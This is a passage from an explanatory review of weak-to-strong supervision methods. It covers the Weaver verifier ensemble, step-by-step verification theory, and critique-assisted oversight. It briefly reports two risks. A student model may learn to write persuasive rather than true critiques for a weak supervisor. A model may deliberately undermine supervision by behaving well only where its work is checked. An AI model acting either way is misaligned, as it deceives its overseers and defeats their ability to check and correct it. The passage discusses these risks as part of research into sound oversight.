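The result for Gemma2-27B matters most for supervision, because this model learned more from the solutions of a weaker 9B model than from its own. The advantage came from the larger number of solutions the 9B model generated. When each model generated only one solution per problem, models trained on the 9B model's data performed worse than those trained on the 27B model's data.

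The 9B model's solutions were also more likely to reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. One problem was to find the probability that three dice show numbers whose product is 180. The numbers must be 5, 6 and 6, in any of three orders, so the answer is 3/216, or 1/72. One generated solution instead used 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, counted three orders, and also reached 1/72. In a manual check of 50 MATH solutions from each model, such false positives were 7% more common in the 9B model's data. However, the students trained on this data did not reason any worse than the others. Yu and colleagues later found that even solutions with wrong answers can teach a model to reason, which may help explain why.

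The experiment used an answer key to remove wrong solutions. Without it, more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models were wrong. Filtering them with a language model as judge lowered this to about 25%. Without the answer key, the 27B model's data gave slightly better results than the 9B model's, whether or not the judge was used. The weaker model's advantage therefore depended on the answer key, which a weak supervisor would usually lack.

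The results were more favourable to the cheaper model when Bansal and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Flash with the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro at equal price. Flash could write 35 solutions for the price of one from Pro. It solved 81% of the problems at least once, against 61.1% for Pro, and its data produced better students even without an answer key. But the students were the same three Gemma models, which solved these problems less reliably than either Gemini model, so this was distillation from a stronger teacher rather than supervision by a weaker one.

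Without filtering, two of the three students did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong ones. Results for the Gemma models were mixed on basic programming problems. With the larger budget, both models solved a similar share of the problems, but the 27B model's data was better for training Gemma-7B.

### Combining many weak verifiers

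A developer can use many different verifiers instead of spending the same computation on asking one verifier many times. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used up to 33 open reward models and language-model judges to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Their method, Weaver, gives more weight to the verifiers that appear more accurate.

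Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree with one another. A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and the verifiers make their mistakes independently. Two verifiers with accuracies a and b then agree with probability

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose verifiers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The only accuracies above 50% that fit these rates are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. If half of all answers are right, and A accepts an answer that B and C reject, the odds that it is right are 9 × 1/4 × 2/3, or 1.5 to 1. That is a 60% chance, although a majority vote would reject the answer.

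The full method allows for verifiers that are more accurate on right answers than on wrong ones, or the reverse. It therefore also requires a rough estimate of the share of answers that are right, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues obtained from correct labels for only 1% of the questions, about five to ten per test. One variant also groups questions by their ratio of right to wrong answers, which seems to require more labels.

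Across four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, a single answer from the 70B model was right 68.4% of the time on average. Accuracy was 72.2% with a majority vote among 100 answers, 69.1% with an unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models, and 87.7% with Weaver. Perfect selection would have reached 91.9%. Adding different verifiers helped more than collecting several scores from each one.

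The gains shrank as the number of verifiers grew, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared errors on hard examples. Shared errors can also distort the accuracy estimates. Suppose A and B are each 70% accurate but make so many of the same mistakes that they agree 90% of the time, while C is 80% accurate and independent of both. The simplified method would estimate accuracies of about 95% for A and B and 63% for C, so the best verifier would get the least weight. A few correct labels could reveal the problem, but without any, the supervisor would see only that A and B agree unusually often.

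Weaver also had trouble with a set of especially hard competition problems, where very few of the answers were right.

The table gives average accuracy for two setups, each with its own set of verifiers, and also shows what can happen when both the weaker and the stronger model get extra computation.

| Selection method | 8B model, verifiers up to 8B | 70B model, verifiers up to 72B |
|---|---|---|
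| Majority vote | 57.2% | 71.6% |
| Weaver | 70.0% | 87.6% |

With Weaver, the 8B model did slightly better than a single answer from the 70B model. But when both models used Weaver, the gap between them grew from 14.4 points to 17.6. The 70B model used larger verifiers, so the two setups didn't use equal computation. Neither setup tests weak supervision directly, because each included verifiers about as large as the model they judged.

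### Building a solution from checked steps

In theory, checking each step as a weak model writes a solution could help it much more than checking its finished answers. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse a weak model that writes a solution one step at a time. They assume that whenever the steps so far are correct, the next one is correct with probability at least α. A single attempt at an L-step solution might then succeed with probability only α^L, which is about one in ten million if α is 0.2 and L is 10.

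With a perfect verifier, the model can retry each step until the verifier accepts it. This takes an average of five tries per step, or about 50 for the whole solution. Even with a limit of 30 tries per step, the chance of getting stuck on at least one step is about 1.2%.

A real verifier has to learn the task and will make mistakes. Accepting a wrong step is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, because the model builds on a wrong step, whereas after a mistaken rejection it can simply try again. Balcan and colleagues prove that, after enough training, the combined system satisfies

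chance of a wrong solution ≤ ε_s

chance of answering "I don't know" ≤ (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ

Here γ is the share of problems on which the weak model meets the assumption about α. ε_s and ε_c depend on how many wrong steps the verifier accepts and how many correct ones it rejects while learning, and δ is a small chance that the guarantee fails. If γ is 0.9, ε_c is 0.05, and ε_s and δ are both 0.01, the system gives a wrong solution at most 1% of the time and answers "I don't know" at most 17% of the time.

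Requiring that the verifier never accept a wrong step can make learning very slow. With 1,000 candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, a learner under this rule can make up to 999 mistakes before it finds the right one. If it may accept a wrong step once, the limit falls to 44 mistakes. If accepting a wrong step counts the same as rejecting a correct one, the limit falls to nine.

The theory requires an expert during training to check the solutions that the model and verifier produce together and point out the first wrong step. Examples collected in advance from a perfect verifier are not always enough, because they don't show what happens after the verifier being trained mistakenly rejects a correct step. A complete set of the correct solutions to each training problem can replace the expert, but this is practical only if each problem has few correct solutions. The proof also assumes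 that one of the candidate verifiers always agrees with the expert.

A further assumption is that the model can extend any correct partial solution it produces into a complete one. This assumption is false if "correct" only means logically valid. In the competition problem with 117 solutions, multiplying both sides of the equation by 7 twice is valid but brings the answer no closer. A proof can also be valid for pages and still lead to a dead end. The expert must therefore judge whether each step is valid and whether it makes progress, which may take nearly as much understanding as solving the problem.

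The model must also have a reasonable chance of finding each step. If a step requires an idea that a weak model almost never produces, α is close to zero and retrying won't help much. Several models with different strengths might do better, since the theory requires only one of them to have a reasonable chance at each step.

### Training on the results of extra computation

Every verdict would require a lot of computation. Snell and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of its own test-time computation and repeating the process. If repeated attempts produce a correct solution and a verifier identifies it, training on that solution could raise the model's pass rate. The next round would then need fewer attempts and might solve harder problems.

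A supervisor could use the same idea to reach careful verdicts with less computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a verifier with about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for verification by over 99.9%. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, so its accuracy on less familiar tasks is uncertain.

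This kind of training also reinforces mistakes, because when the supervisor's majority verdict is wrong, the supervisor learns to give that verdict more often in a single attempt. A supervisor that trains on its own verdicts therefore needs an outside check, such as tests or a sample of correct labels, to show whether it is becoming more accurate or just more consistent.

### Help from the stronger model

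A weak supervisor can also get help from the model it supervises. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, Ansh distinguishes two responses to weak supervision. Scalable oversight tries to make the supervisor stronger, while weak-to-strong training tries to make the student learn the right lesson from imperfect labels. Ansh argues that researchers should combine the two and proposes two ways to do so.

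In one proposal, a person compares two answers from a model and can ask the model to criticize both. The person then chooses one and records how confident they are in the choice. A reward model trains either on only the confident choices or on all of them with a penalty, as in the method from Burns and colleagues, that encourages confident predictions. The critiques are meant to improve the labels, and the confidence ratings or the penalty should limit the harm from labels that are still wrong.

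In the other, a person divides a task into parts and gives each part to a weak model. A stronger model then learns to imitate the whole team. Developers could add random noise to the team's labels, hoping that the stronger model learns the task and not the team's mistakes. But noise doesn't remove mistakes the team makes consistently, so this may not be enough.

Wen and colleagues tried a form of assisted supervision called critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong student to write critiques that help its weak teacher. None of the existing methods that the researchers tuned by hand, including critic training, exceeded a PGR of 0.23 on preference data. This is only weak evidence against the approach, because they report that reinforcement learning methods mostly failed on models this small and might work better on more capable ones.

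The supervisor also has to be able to use the help. A critique is of little use to a supervisor that can't follow it, and Ansh notes that the GPT-2-level supervisors in the experiments by Burns and colleagues were much too weak for this kind of assistance. If a supervisor can follow a critique but not check it, and the student's reward depends on the supervisor's verdict, the student may learn to write critiques that are persuasive instead of true.

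Testing any of these combinations requires correct answers that the supervisor doesn't have. Ansh suggests using tasks where researchers know the answers but withhold them from everyone taking part. The one exception is that a weak model standing in for a person may first train on some correct labels. Developers could also train a strong model in a difficult field where people can judge the work well, and hope that what it learns carries over to an equally difficult field where they can't. Ansh's tentative example is going from designing secure cryptography to AI safety research. Ansh expects this jump between subjects to be easier than the jump from easy tasks to hard ones that it would replace. This approach would not protect against a model that deliberately undermines its supervision, since such a model could behave well in the field where people can check its work and badly in the other.
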